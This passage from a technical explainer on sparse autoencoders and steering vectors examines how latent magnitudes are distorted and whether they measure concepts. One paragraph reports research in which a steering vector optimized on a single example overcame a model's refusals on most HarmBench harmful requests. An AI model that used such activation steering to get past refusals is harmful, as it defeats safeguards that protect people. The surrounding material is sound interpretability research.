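2. The *threshold* adds a learned bias β_i, usually negative, and applies ReLU. The result is the latent's magnitude, ẑ_i = ReLU(b_i · (x − c) + β_i), which is zero for most latents.
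3. The *decoder* multiplies each magnitude by the latent's learned direction a_i, adds up the results and adds c back. The sum is the rebuilt vector x̂.

Training adjusts all the learned numbers to minimize the average *loss* over many activation vectors:

|x − x̂|² + λ(ẑ_1 + ... + ẑ_m).

The first part measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds x. The second penalizes total activation, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Some versions add a third part to revive latents that never activate.

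In the earlier text, cat has magnitude 2, happy has magnitude 5 and the constant offset is (10, −2), so x = (15, 2). If the autoencoder has learned the exact probe vectors, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), and both biases are 0, the encoder returns 2 and 5 and the decoder rebuilds x exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. If both biases were −0.5, the magnitudes would be 1.5 and 4.5, the rebuilt vector would be (14.2, 1.6), and the loss would be 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4.

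The loss has no term for particular concepts, such as cats or happiness. Researchers hope that the dictionary with the lowest loss is also the one the model uses, but much of the work on autoencoders is about how the two differ.

### Fixing the unit

Doubling a direction's length and halving its magnitude leaves the rebuilt vector unchanged. For example, 6 × (1, 0) and 3 × (2, 0) both equal (6, 0). With a penalty on total activation, training would therefore make the directions very long and the magnitudes very small, which would reduce the penalty almost to zero without making the magnitudes any sparser.

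Researchers therefore usually keep every direction at length 1. Vompa, for example, rescales the directions after each training update. A magnitude of 3 then means that the latent adds a vector of length 3 to the activation vector. The length of 1 is only a convention, so these magnitudes can differ from the model's own. If the model's vector for cat has length 2, a text with cat at magnitude 1 on the model's scale should have a magnitude of 2 on the dictionary's scale.

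### Shrinkage

Even with perfect directions, the penalty on total activation makes the readings too low. Barin-Pacela and colleagues write the loss with a factor of one half on the squared error. For a single active concept with a true magnitude of 3 and a penalty of 0.5, it becomes

½(3 − ẑ)² + 0.5ẑ.

The correct reading, ẑ = 3, gives a loss of 1.5, but the minimum loss is 1.375, at ẑ = 2.5. Lowering the reading from 3 reduces the penalty at a constant rate, while the squared-error term at first hardly grows. At 2.5, the error term grows as fast as the penalty falls. (Without the factor of one half, the minimum is at 2.75.) A true magnitude of 1 is read as 0.5, and anything below 0.5 is read as 0, so weak concepts lose a larger fraction of their magnitude.

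Adding 0.5 back to each positive reading would correct these examples, but shrinkage also depends on which concepts are active together. With the same penalty, cat at 2 and happy at 5 give readings of 1.69 and 4.69, a loss of only 0.31 each. For the three color vectors, red and green, both at 2, each give a reading of 1. Red and green partly cancel, so lowering both magnitudes changes their sum relatively little, and the penalty can reduce them further.

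Several encoders avoid this problem by separating the test for whether a latent is active from the estimate of its magnitude. A *gated* encoder uses a separate calculation for each and applies the penalty only to the test. *JumpReLU* sets readings below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, readings of 3, 0.6 and 0.3 become 3, 0.6 and 0, whereas ReLU with a bias of −0.5 would give 2.5, 0.1 and 0. The penalty usually used with JumpReLU depends on how many latents are active, so it does little to push down the magnitudes of active latents.

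*TopK* needs no penalty because it keeps only the k largest readings for each activation vector. It keeps k readings even when a text involves fewer concepts, and it drops readings of real concepts when a text involves more. *BatchTopK* instead keeps the largest readings across a batch of vectors, so some vectors get more than k and others fewer.

These encoders remove shrinkage but not interference. If the reading of 0.6 in the example is false, JumpReLU passes it on in full, while ReLU would reduce it to 0.1. All of them read each concept with one dot product and a threshold, so the limits on linear readers still apply.

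### Absorption

Every word that is a form of "short" starts with S. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" by orthogonal vectors of length 1, both at magnitude 1 on such a word. An autoencoder with one latent for each would have two active latents and a total activation of 2. It could instead point the "short" latent along the sum of the two vectors and switch the "starts with S" latent off, which would rebuild the same vector with one active latent at magnitude √2 ≈ 1.41. This solution is sparser by either measure, so training favors it.

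Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem *absorption*. They first produced it with four orthogonal concepts and four latents. The autoencoder recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently. But when one concept occurred only alongside a more general one, the general concept's latent stopped responding whenever the specific concept was present.

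They then found the "short" case in an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent responds to most tokens that start with S but has a magnitude of zero on "short", where a latent for the word itself responds instead. The second latent's direction overlaps with "starts with S" about a fifth as much as the first latent's, but its magnitude is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of that concept to the activation vector. Switching the second latent off sharply reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. This effect disappeared when the team removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction beforehand, so that component caused the effect.

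The team found absorption in all of the hundreds of autoencoders it tested. For magnitudes, this error is worse than noise because it is systematic and hard to notice. Someone who checks the main latent on "snake" and "silver" will conclude that it measures "starts with S", and will then take a reading of zero on "short" to mean that the word doesn't start with S. Absorption can also be partial. If "starts with S" has magnitude 3 and "short" has magnitude 1, the "short" latent can represent one unit of "starts with S", which leaves the main latent reading 2.

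### Hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two concepts. A different error appears when there are fewer latents than concepts, as is probably always true for language models. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025, *Feature Hedging*) studied an autoencoder with one latent and two orthogonal concepts. The first concept was present in 25% of inputs, and the second was present in a fifth of those inputs and no others.

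The ideal latent would respond only to the first concept. The trained latent pointed mostly along the first concept, with about a quarter as much of the second mixed in. Its value is about 0.97 when the first concept is present alone at magnitude 1, and 1.21 when both are present, even though the first concept's magnitude is the same. Mixing in the second concept lowers the squared error because the reconstruction then includes a little of that concept, which would otherwise be missing entirely. The paper calls this *hedging*.

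Any correlation between two concepts is enough to mix them in one latent, even without a strict hierarchy. If the concepts tend to occur together, the latent for one includes a positive amount of the other. A strong enough penalty on total activation can prevent this, because the mixed latent also responds when only the second concept is present. If the concepts tend to avoid each other, the latent includes a negative amount, and the penalty does not help. When the two concepts were independent, the latent was correct, but the constant vector c included the second concept at its average magnitude.

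To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continued training. The old latents' directions moved along the new ones by more than chance, which should not happen without hedging. This occurred at every size tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the movement was largest in autoencoders with 4,096 or fewer. In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages took over part of an older latent for "rel", the attribute web pages use to link to style sheets.

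Enlarging an autoencoder reduces hedging but worsens absorption, and shrinking it does the reverse. *Matryoshka* autoencoders are designed to prevent absorption by requiring the first few latents to rebuild the activation vector on their own, then progressively larger groups, up to the full set. The first latents then have to cover general concepts without gaps, but each small group behaves like a narrow autoencoder and so is prone to hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues adjusted the weight of each group until the two effects roughly cancelled. This worked almost perfectly in a toy model and improved most scores on Gemma-2-2B, but they do not expect one weight per group to balance every pair of concepts.

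### Choosing how many latents are active

Researchers also have to decide how many latents should be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that there is a correct number, and that using a different one corrupts the learned directions. Researchers often treat the choice instead as a trade-off with no wrong answer, in which fewer active latents give a simpler description but a less accurate reconstruction.

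One experiment used 50 concepts with orthogonal directions and correlated activations in 100 dimensions. On average, 11 concepts were active at once. BatchTopK autoencoders were trained on this data with one latent per concept. With 11 active latents, the autoencoder recovered every direction. With 18, it recovered many directions but mixed up others. With only 5, every latent was a mixture of concepts. The concepts were not in superposition and there were enough latents for all of them, so the wrong sparsity alone caused these errors.

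If a text involves 11 concepts but only 5 latents can be active, each active latent reduces the error by also representing concepts that correlate with its own. An autoencoder with the true directions and 5 active latents had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained one, whose directions mixed concepts, had an error of 2.73. Researchers usually prefer the dictionary that gives the better reconstruction at a given sparsity, so here they would reject the correct one.

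Most pairs of concepts in language rarely occur together, so negative mixtures should be common when too few latents can be active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of the Harry Potter concept. Its reading would fall whenever a text mentioned Harry Potter, even though the mention has nothing to do with French poetry.

In a real model, nobody knows the correct number of active latents. The paper proposes estimating it from the average overlap between the learned directions, since latents that mix in the same concepts point in more similar directions. In the toy model, this average was lowest at exactly 11 active latents. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose steeply once fewer than about 200 latents were active, and simple classifiers built on a few latents also worked best near 200. The average overlap is better for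 ruling out values that are too low than for finding the best one, because one of the Gemma curves was almost flat over a wide range. Many publicly available autoencoders have fewer than 100 active latents, so their magnitudes may often mix several concepts.

Starting training with too many active latents is safer than starting with too few. In the toy model, the autoencoder still found the right directions when training began with 20 active latents and gradually reduced the number to 11. When training began with 2 and increased the number to 11, many directions stayed wrong.

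### Unfamiliar combinations and wrong directions

A wrong magnitude could come from wrong directions or from a poor encoder. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used the artificial data on which linear probes had performed poorly with withheld combinations. They chose random representation vectors for 50 to 10,000 concepts and set the number of dimensions just high enough for sparse recovery to work. For example, they used 47 dimensions for 100 concepts with 10 active at once. Each active concept had a random magnitude between 0 and 1.

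The concepts active alongside the first concept came from the first half of the list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. A simple classifier, trained on each method's estimated magnitudes, predicted whether the first concept's magnitude was high.

An iterative solver given the true dictionary stayed about 97% accurate regardless of the number of concepts, so the new combinations do not make the problem harder when the dictionary is correct. Linear probes did much worse at recovering many magnitudes at once. In the largest setting, probes fitted to the true magnitudes of all 10,000 concepts gave readings whose average correlation with the true values was below 0.1.

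The autoencoders did no better overall than the probes. To find out why, the team kept each trained autoencoder's directions but replaced its encoder with the iterative solver. For most autoencoder types, the correlation between the estimated and true magnitudes stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4 with either method. The learned directions had the right lengths but pointed the wrong way, which a better method of reading magnitudes can't correct.

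TopK was a partial exception. With 100 concepts, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, but with 5,000 concepts it failed like the others. It kept the right number of latents, about 10, but only around 3% matched concepts that were present.

The team also tested classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the magnitudes with the directions fixed and updating the directions with the magnitudes fixed. With up to 500 concepts, this method was right about 92% of the time on new combinations, compared with 83% for the probes. But with 10,000 concepts, the correlation between its magnitudes and the true ones fell to about 0.3. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning the directions is the main obstacle, and that the field needs methods that work with many concepts.

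The evidence for this is strong at small sizes but weaker at large ones, because these tests used only 5,000 training vectors. With 10,000 concepts and 10 active at once, a typical concept appears in about five training vectors, which is very little data for learning its direction. In a separate test with 100 concepts, increasing the training data from 100 to 1,000 vectors raised the correlation for dictionary learning from about 0.5 to 0.98. The autoencoders barely improved even with 100,000 vectors, and the JumpReLU version got worse. The paper doesn't report a similar test at 10,000 concepts, so dictionary learning may have failed there partly because it had too little data.

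A wrong encoder can also cause errors. In a smaller test with three concepts in two dimensions, an encoder with an extra layer recovered the magnitudes almost perfectly for the combinations it was trained on, but it encoded the withheld combination as one of those pairs.

The gains on language models were small. The team trained classifiers on eight sets of labeled texts, using the magnitudes from a dictionary of 16,384 directions for Gemma-2-2B. The classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy with classical dictionary learning, 95.6% with the raw activation vectors and 94.6% with a TopK autoencoder. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, the figures were 92.4%, 92.2% and 92.2%. These texts did not contain deliberately withheld combinations, so the advantage seen in the artificial data had little chance to appear. Because a classifier can combine thousands of magnitudes, its accuracy is also weak evidence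 that any single one measures a concept correctly.

### Encoders that correct themselves

Vompa's autoencoders from the previous section learn their directions together with an encoder that corrects its own estimates. The version with iterative hard thresholding starts from a TopK encoder's estimate and adjusts it repeatedly, and training also sets the size of each adjustment.

In CLIP, eight rounds of correction raised the share of variance the autoencoder could rebuild from 70% to 76%. In Qwen3-4B, four rounds hardly changed how much the rebuilt activations damaged the model's predictions, and eight or sixteen rounds increased the damage. Matching pursuit did the least damage in both models.

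Every encoder rebuilt about 99.9% of the variance in Qwen3-4B, but the damage to the model's predictions differed by a factor of three. A few extremely large magnitudes may account for most of this variance, so an encoder can score well by rebuilding those accurately and everything else poorly. The limit of 32 active latents may also have distorted the directions, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that values near 200 worked best in two smaller models.

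Matching pursuit does less damage, but its magnitudes can still be wrong. This type of autoencoder normally uses the plain version of the method, which never revises a magnitude after setting it. On the vector (5, 4), where cat is 2 and happy is 5, it picks happy first and assigns it the full dot product of 6.2. That leaves (1.28, −0.96), from which it reads cat as 1.28. It picks the correct directions but gets both magnitudes wrong. An iterative solver would avoid this error by adjusting both magnitudes together.

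Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tested such autoencoders on artificial data whose true concepts were known. They built activation vectors from 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once, and made the concepts correlated and partly hierarchical. They then trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on 200 million examples. Those with matching pursuit reconstructed the vectors well, but they did so by combining wrong directions that happened to fit. Matryoshka autoencoders learned the most accurate directions but reconstructed the vectors poorly. No design recovered the concepts perfectly, even though the data were exact weighted sums and so met the assumption behind autoencoders.

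### Is there one true dictionary?

These artificial tests use a true dictionary chosen in advance, but it isn't obvious that a language model has one. Two dictionaries might rebuild the same activation vectors equally well yet assign different magnitudes to every text.

The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues largely rules this out. Stated exactly, its assumptions are:

- Every activation vector is exactly Az, where the representation vectors have length 1, no magnitude is negative, and at most k of the m concepts are active.
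- No sparse combination of representation vectors comes close to cancelling out. For some fixed γ above zero, |Av| is at least γ|v| for every list v with at most 2k nonzero entries. This is the lower half of the restricted isometry property.
- The texts are rich enough. For every choice of k concepts, some texts activate exactly those k, and their magnitudes vary so freely that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces could contain them all.

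Suppose another dictionary meets the second assumption and rebuilds every vector exactly, using at most k′ of its m′ directions for each. By the theorem, it must be the original dictionary in a different order if m′ = m and k′ = k, if k′ < k, or if m′ < m and k′ < 2k. The theorem does not rule out different dictionaries that are larger than the original and use at least as many active concepts.

Peng and colleagues call the concepts in this unique dictionary *atomic*. The assumptions are demanding. With 100 active concepts out of a million, the third assumption requires texts for each of about 10⁴⁴² combinations. It also fails whenever one concept implies another, which is exactly when absorption occurs. For example, no text contains "short" without "starts with S".

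A second theorem, the *recovery principle*, is closer to practice because it covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately correct. It applies when the dictionary's loss is close to the best possible, the dictionary uses the correct number of active concepts, and no concept almost always accompanies another. Under these conditions, a dictionary with m directions recovers any concept whose frequency is at least a constant times the combined frequency of all concepts beyond the m most common. A larger dictionary should therefore add rarer concepts while keeping the common ones.

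The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th concept on the list is proportional to 1/i², a dictionary of 4,096 directions provably recovers only about 64 concepts, multiplied by an unknown constant. In simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share.

Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models that turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on vectors for 90 million texts, and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Of the 4,096 directions in one autoencoder for the Google model, 72.6% had a match in each of the five larger ones, compared with 69.4% for the Nvidia model. More common latents were more likely to have matches at every size, as the theory predicts.

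Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal components, which capture the main patterns of variation in each collection, the share was typically 1% and at most 15%. Similarity between the texts is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the autoencoders agree.

A cosine similarity of 0.7 is far above chance in 3,000 or 4,000 dimensions, but it still allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Two matching directions can therefore be active on largely the same texts but have noticeably different magnitudes on them. When the team matched latents by their magnitudes across texts, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7, the shares fell to 59.7% for the Google model and 66.4% for the Nvidia model. The tests covered only vectors for whole texts, not the residual stream of a model that writes text, where most work on autoencoders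 is done.

These results are more encouraging than earlier ones. Peng and colleagues cite studies in which autoencoders learned different directions even when only the random numbers used to start training differed. The recovery principle is compatible with some of this variation, because it does not guarantee that rare concepts are recovered and it assumes the correct sparsity. But about 30% of the directions in the 4,096-latent autoencoders lacked a match in at least one larger autoencoder, and nobody can tell from a single autoencoder which ones.

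The other common objection is that concepts split as autoencoders grow, so that a latent for mathematics is replaced by separate latents for algebra and geometry. If this continued forever, there would be no final dictionary. Peng and colleagues predict that the general latent will return once the autoencoder is large enough. If a single latent has to represent the concepts pet, dog and cat, its best direction is a blend that responds to all three. With two latents, the best directions are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and neither latent responds to every pet. With three, pet, dog and cat can each have their own latent.

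They found this pattern in latents for texts that begin with particular letters. In an autoencoder with 512 latents, the latent for the letter "a" responded to 96% of the texts beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the share fell to 24%, because a new latent responded to most of these texts instead. With 131,072 latents, it returned to 95%. For the letter "a", the dip disappeared when the team allowed the smaller autoencoders as many active latents as the largest ones. This supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's conclusion that too few active latents cause concepts to merge.

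Even a dictionary that recovers both the general and the specific concept can leave their magnitudes undetermined. Suppose z_dog is zero whenever z_pet is zero. For any positive number c,

z_pet a_pet + z_dog a_dog = (z_pet + c z_dog) a_pet + z_dog (a_dog − c a_pet).

Both sides equal the same activation vector, and each uses at most two active concepts. With c = 0.5, a text with pet and dog both at magnitude 1 on the left side has pet at 1.5 on the right. For a text about a cat, both sides give pet the same magnitude. The two dictionaries therefore identify the same texts as involving pets, but only the right side's dictionary gives pet a higher magnitude for a dog than for a cat.

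## Whether a larger magnitude means more of a concept

Even a perfect dictionary and a perfect reader give us only numbers. If a concept has magnitude 4 on one text and 2 on another, we still have to work out what there is twice as much of. Researchers interpret magnitudes in at least four ways:

- as intensity, meaning how much of the concept the text contains
- as confidence, meaning how sure the model is that the concept applies
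- as effect, meaning how much the concept changes the model's later computation
- as presence, where only the difference between zero and nonzero counts

Three texts involving anger show how these meanings differ. In the first, someone writes "I'm a little annoyed". In the second, someone threatens to kill a friend, possibly as a joke. In the third, the writer of a furious letter of complaint is halfway through typing an order number.

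| Text | Intensity | Confidence | Effect on the next word | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild annoyance | low | high | some | yes |
| Possible joke | high if serious | medium | large | yes |
| Furious letter, mid-number | high | high | almost none | yes |

The magnitude should be lowest for the first text if it measures intensity, for the second if it measures confidence, and for the third if it measures effect. If it measures only whether the concept is present, it can't be used to rank the texts.

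A magnitude can also combine intensity and confidence. If a model multiplies the two, a text that is certainly 20% angry gets the same magnitude as one that has a 20% chance of being fully angry. Olah's scaling condition allows magnitude to represent either intensity or confidence, but the weekday vectors fit confidence better because they move closer to zero when a prompt is ambiguous.

A concept's effect also depends on the later layers. If their weights are almost at right angles to the concept's representation vector, adding that vector changes very little. Two concepts with equal magnitudes can therefore have very different effects.

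### Ratings of text at different magnitudes

The best-known evidence that magnitude tracks relevance comes from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. They picked four latents that looked easy to interpret, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for brain science. For each latent, they took about 1,000 activations and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the latent's description fitted the text.

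Claude 3 Opus rated all the texts with strong activations as highly consistent with the description, but consistency fell with the activation's magnitude. The bridge latent's largest activations were nearly all on mentions of the bridge, while smaller ones also occurred on similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions.

The magnitudes therefore follow a pattern, but it has more than one possible explanation. A low magnitude on a text about another bridge could mean that the text is slightly related to the Golden Gate Bridge, or that the model assigns a low probability to the text being about it. It could also come from an error in the learned dictionary, or from interference. Templeton and colleagues raise these possibilities without deciding between them, and they don't expect very weak activations to mean much.

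*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that a latent's strongest examples don't represent all of its activations. The ratings are good evidence that the latent stands for the bridge at very high magnitudes, but strong activations are a small share of the total. Most nonzero activations fall in the range where the latent is less specific to the bridge.

These ratings also cover only texts on which the latent is active, so they can't reveal relevant texts that it misses. In July 2024, Anthropic tested whether latents are active on texts relevant to their concepts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10 for their relevance to each of the four concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to study. For the other three, the team took the snippets rated 9 or 10 and checked whether the concept's latent was active on any token.

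On most of them it was not. The brain-science latent stayed at zero throughout a passage about proteins that may stop nerve fibers from regrowing, which Claude had rated 10. The tourist-attractions latent stayed at zero on a description of Angkor Wat, and the transit-infrastructure latent stayed at zero on a discussion of ring roads and tunnel building. Claude had rated both of these snippets 9.

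Other latents were active in some of the missed snippets. One tends to be active very close to the word "brain", often where the brain-science latent is not. Another, for the history of tourist attractions, was active in every snippet rated 9 or higher for tourism, but not in every lower-rated one. The latent that was active in the most brain-science snippets, however, seems to respond to experimental methods in studies of people, which need not involve the brain.

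The missed texts are a bigger problem than the weak activations for the claim that a larger magnitude means more of a concept, because a text entirely about neuroscience can have a lower magnitude than one that barely mentions it. Anthropic presented the results as preliminary. The dictionary may cause part of the problem, since absorption produces this kind of gap. The ratings also describe a whole snippet, while a magnitude belongs to one token, and predicting the next word there may require only one aspect of the topic.

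### Keeping only presence or absence

Some researchers avoid the question by discarding the magnitudes. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) records only whether each latent is active, on the grounds that magnitude is "not a well-understood or highly interpretable quantitative property", though it does use magnitudes to help generate descriptions of the latents. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) compares a transformer with Mamba, a different type of language model, and counts a latent as present on a token whenever its magnitude is above zero.

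This gives the weakest and least specific activations the same weight as the strongest. A higher cutoff would exclude them, but to choose one, researchers need to know what the magnitudes mean.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) trains networks with binary readings. The networks select readings as a TopK autoencoder does and then set each positive one to exactly 1, so a latent adds either its whole direction or nothing. The paper mainly uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP block's output from its input. The researchers tried this because an ordinary latent can respond to different things at different magnitudes. One responds to documentation inside Python code in the top seven tenths of its range, but to all sorts of text at lower magnitudes.

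The team scored each latent by having a language model describe it and then use the description to predict where it was active. On SmolLM2-135M, a small model, the binary latents scored at least as well on average as the ordinary ones at every layer tested. But replacing the model's MLP blocks with binary transcoders harmed its predictions more than replacing them with ordinary ones. Some binary latents also had no recognizable meaning and were active very often, one on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary latent was active on more than a tenth. When the team weighted latents by how often they were active, the ordinary ones scored slightly higher.

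Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information usually held in weak activations had moved into these very frequent latents. The model's predictions get worse when the amounts are lost, which is good evidence that magnitudes carry more information than presence alone. But the experiment doesn't establish that the amounts measure the concept in the latent's description. The loss may not matter for simple classification. After extra training, the binary transcoders did better than ordinary ones in three of four layers on a test that detects concepts from a few latents.

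*Alex Gibson's Shortform* makes an argument about neurons that suggests a way to test whether "lower activation means less of the concept" is a complete explanation. If it were, it would apply just as well after any transformation that preserves the activations' order and their two extremes. For example, squaring activations between 0 and 1 turns 0.5 into 0.25 but leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. If squaring them changes what the network does, the exact amounts matter and the explanation is incomplete.

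Common scores for latents often don't show whether a larger magnitude means more of the concept. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) scores a latent by the probability that it is more active on a text with the concept than on one without it. Suppose the concept is present to degrees 1, 2 and 3 in three texts and absent from the rest. A latent that is inactive on the rest gets a perfect score whether its magnitudes on the three texts are 1, 2 and 3 or 3, 1 and 2.

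### Changing a magnitude by steering

Researchers test whether a magnitude affects later computation by changing it and observing the output. *Steering* adds a chosen vector v, multiplied by a coefficient α, to the activation vector x while the model is running, giving x + αv. *Power Steering* describes a common method in which v is the difference between the average activations for the two sides of paired prompts that evoke opposite concepts, such as love and hate.

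Researchers can also use a direction from a learned dictionary as v. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, from May 2024, describes turning up the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, after which the model's replies began to focus on the bridge. A third way is to find v by gradient descent, which adjusts its entries step by step to make a desired output more likely.

If steering follows Olah's two conditions, a larger α should give more of the same behavior, and adding two steering vectors should give both behaviors. Successful steering is a large part of the usual case for linear representations, but steering doesn't work on every model. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested three methods on 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. In several families, the methods brought no improvement or made results worse, even after extensive tuning.

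### One direction, four tasks

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed steering vectors that break both predictions. Hewitt trained each vector by gradient descent to make good responses for a task more likely, with a KL penalty to discourage large changes to the model's output probabilities. One task was to write with negative sentiment. For example, when asked for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, the steered model should write something that another language model judges to be negative.

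In the first experiment, Hewitt learned one vector v and four coefficients. Adding α_1 v steers the model toward only the first task, adding α_2 v toward only the second, and so on. The direction is the same each time, so the length alone determines the task. This is evidence against the premise that intensity is scaling, which implies that a longer vector should produce more of the same behavior.

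The second experiment used two vectors, u and w, that each steer for a different task. Their sum, u + w, steers for a third, unrelated task. If composition were addition, the sum should steer for both original tasks, so this result is evidence against that premise.

Hewitt accepts that networks contain a surprising amount of linear structure and that some directions may be truly linear. But Hewitt concludes that researchers who want to monitor or control a model should not rely on linearity and should thoroughly test what each intervention does.

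Both results could occur in a network whose activation vectors are exact weighted sums. Suppose three concepts have orthogonal representation vectors a_1, a_2 and a_3. The later layers carry out task 3 whenever the third concept's magnitude is at least 1, and otherwise carry out task 1 or 2, whichever concept is stronger. Now let

u = a_1 + 0.5 a_3 and w = a_2 + 0.5 a_3.

If the magnitudes of all three concepts start at zero, adding u gives (1, 0, 0.5), so the model does task 1. Adding w gives (0, 1, 0.5), so it does task 2. Adding 2u gives (2, 0, 1), and adding u + w gives (1, 1, 1), so it does task 3 in both cases.

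The magnitudes in this example add and scale exactly. The nonlinear step comes afterward, and u contains two concepts even though it steers for only one task at its original length. The experiments therefore don't rule out that a layer's activation vectors are weighted sums. They do refute the assumption that a vector that steers for a task must be the representation vector of a matching concept. That is enough to support Hewitt's practical advice, because a researcher who tested u only at its original length would be wrong about 2u.

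Normalization may also contribute. Suppose x = (10, 0) and v = (0, 1). Adding 2v turns the activation vector by 11 degrees, 10v by 45 degrees and 50v by 79 degrees. The next layer receives a copy rescaled to a fixed length, so a larger coefficient gives it more of v and less of x. The four coefficients in the first experiment may therefore give later layers quite different mixtures of x and v.

### Vectors that no text would produce

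Optimizing a vector by gradient descent can produce one that gives the desired output but moves the activations to values that no ordinary text would produce. Training never shaped the model's behavior at those values, so that behavior may reveal little about how the model represents real text.

Hewitt anticipates this objection but sees no reason to call dictionary directions or differences between averages more natural than optimized vectors. An average of activation vectors is also an odd object in a space with thousands of dimensions, and optimized vectors steer better and degrade the text less. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" and explain how the definition excludes these counterexamples.

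Some optimized vectors work far beyond the examples used to find them. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes a vector trained on a single example to make a model comply with a harmful request. It overcame the model's refusals on up to 96.9% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. But a vector that works on many prompts can still push the activations further than any text would.

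We could call x + αv "natural" if it lies close to the activation vectors of real texts. Researchers could then measure how far the activations of ordinary texts extend along v and check whether they reach all four of Hewitt's lengths. If they reach only the shortest, the other three tasks show how the model extrapolates rather than how it represents text. This definition would also weaken the case for linearity, because adding a large multiple of a vector from averages or a dictionary can also move the activation outside the normal range, and successful steering at such strengths would no longer count as evidence.

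### Reading a magnitude and writing one

Another possible reply is that Hewitt tested only writing to the activation vector. A probe that measures anger in ordinary text adds nothing to the vector, so it can be accurate even if adding its direction has strange effects. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that different methods did best at detecting a concept and at steering. Differences between averages were among the best methods for detection, but for steering, asking the model in the prompt worked better than any method that edits activations.

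In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) similarly found that function vectors could steer a model even when the logit lens could not decode the answer. Function vectors are average differences taken from prompts that demonstrate a task. The logit lens uses the model's own output matrix to convert a middle layer's activations into scores for possible next tokens. Nadaf studied 12 tasks and six models, and had expected steering and the logit lens to fail in the same cases, when the model lacked the relevant information. However, the logit lens is only one fixed way to decode activations, so a probe trained for the layer might have succeeded.

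This reply is more useful for monitoring than for control. Hewitt's results don't make a probe less accurate on ordinary text, but they weaken a common test of whether the model uses what the probe reads. If adding the probe's direction changes the output as expected, the change may come from another effect of adding the vector.

### Position stored as size

Hewitt wanted counterexamples in large language models because one of the clearest earlier ones, the onion-like encoding of position in GRUs, came from much smaller networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained GRUs to read a sequence of tokens and repeat it. A GRU has to keep the whole sequence, including its order, in one vector. The larger networks gave different positions different directions, but the smallest ones used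 the same directions for every position and marked each position with a different order of magnitude.

In a simplified version, the letter A has the vector (1, 0), B has (0, 1), the first position has a scale of 1 and the second a scale of 0.1. The sequence AB is then (1, 0.1), BA is (0.1, 1) and AA is (1.1, 0). The readings for A are 1, 0.1 and 1.1. A reading of 1 means A is in first place and 0.1 means it is in second place, so AB doesn't contain ten times as much A as BA does.

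To decode AA, a reader identifies A as the strongest letter and subtracts it at the first position's scale. This leaves (0.1, 0), which is another A at the second position's scale. No single dot product can detect an A in second place, because it would be ten times as large for an A in first place. Csordás and colleagues confirmed that the networks rely on this kind of code by learning each position's scale and using it to change the stored tokens. A transformer has less need for such a code because it keeps a separate activation vector for each token.

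### Numbers on a helix

Numbers are the most obvious case in which to expect a longer vector to mean "more". *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent whole numbers along a helix when adding them. The helix combines a straight line with several circles. One circle repeats every 10 numbers, so a number's position on it gives its last digit. The others repeat every 2, 5 and 100 numbers.

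With only the circle of 10, and with the line centered on 50, the number n has the vector

((n − 50)/100, cos(36n°), sin(36n°)).

The vectors for 5 and 95 are then (−0.45, −1, 0) and (0.45, −1, 0), which have the same length, and the vector for 50 is shorter than both. Scaling a vector also doesn't scale the number it represents. The vector for 20 is (−0.3, 1, 0), and doubling it gives (−0.6, 2, 0), but the vector for 40 is (−0.1, 1, 0).

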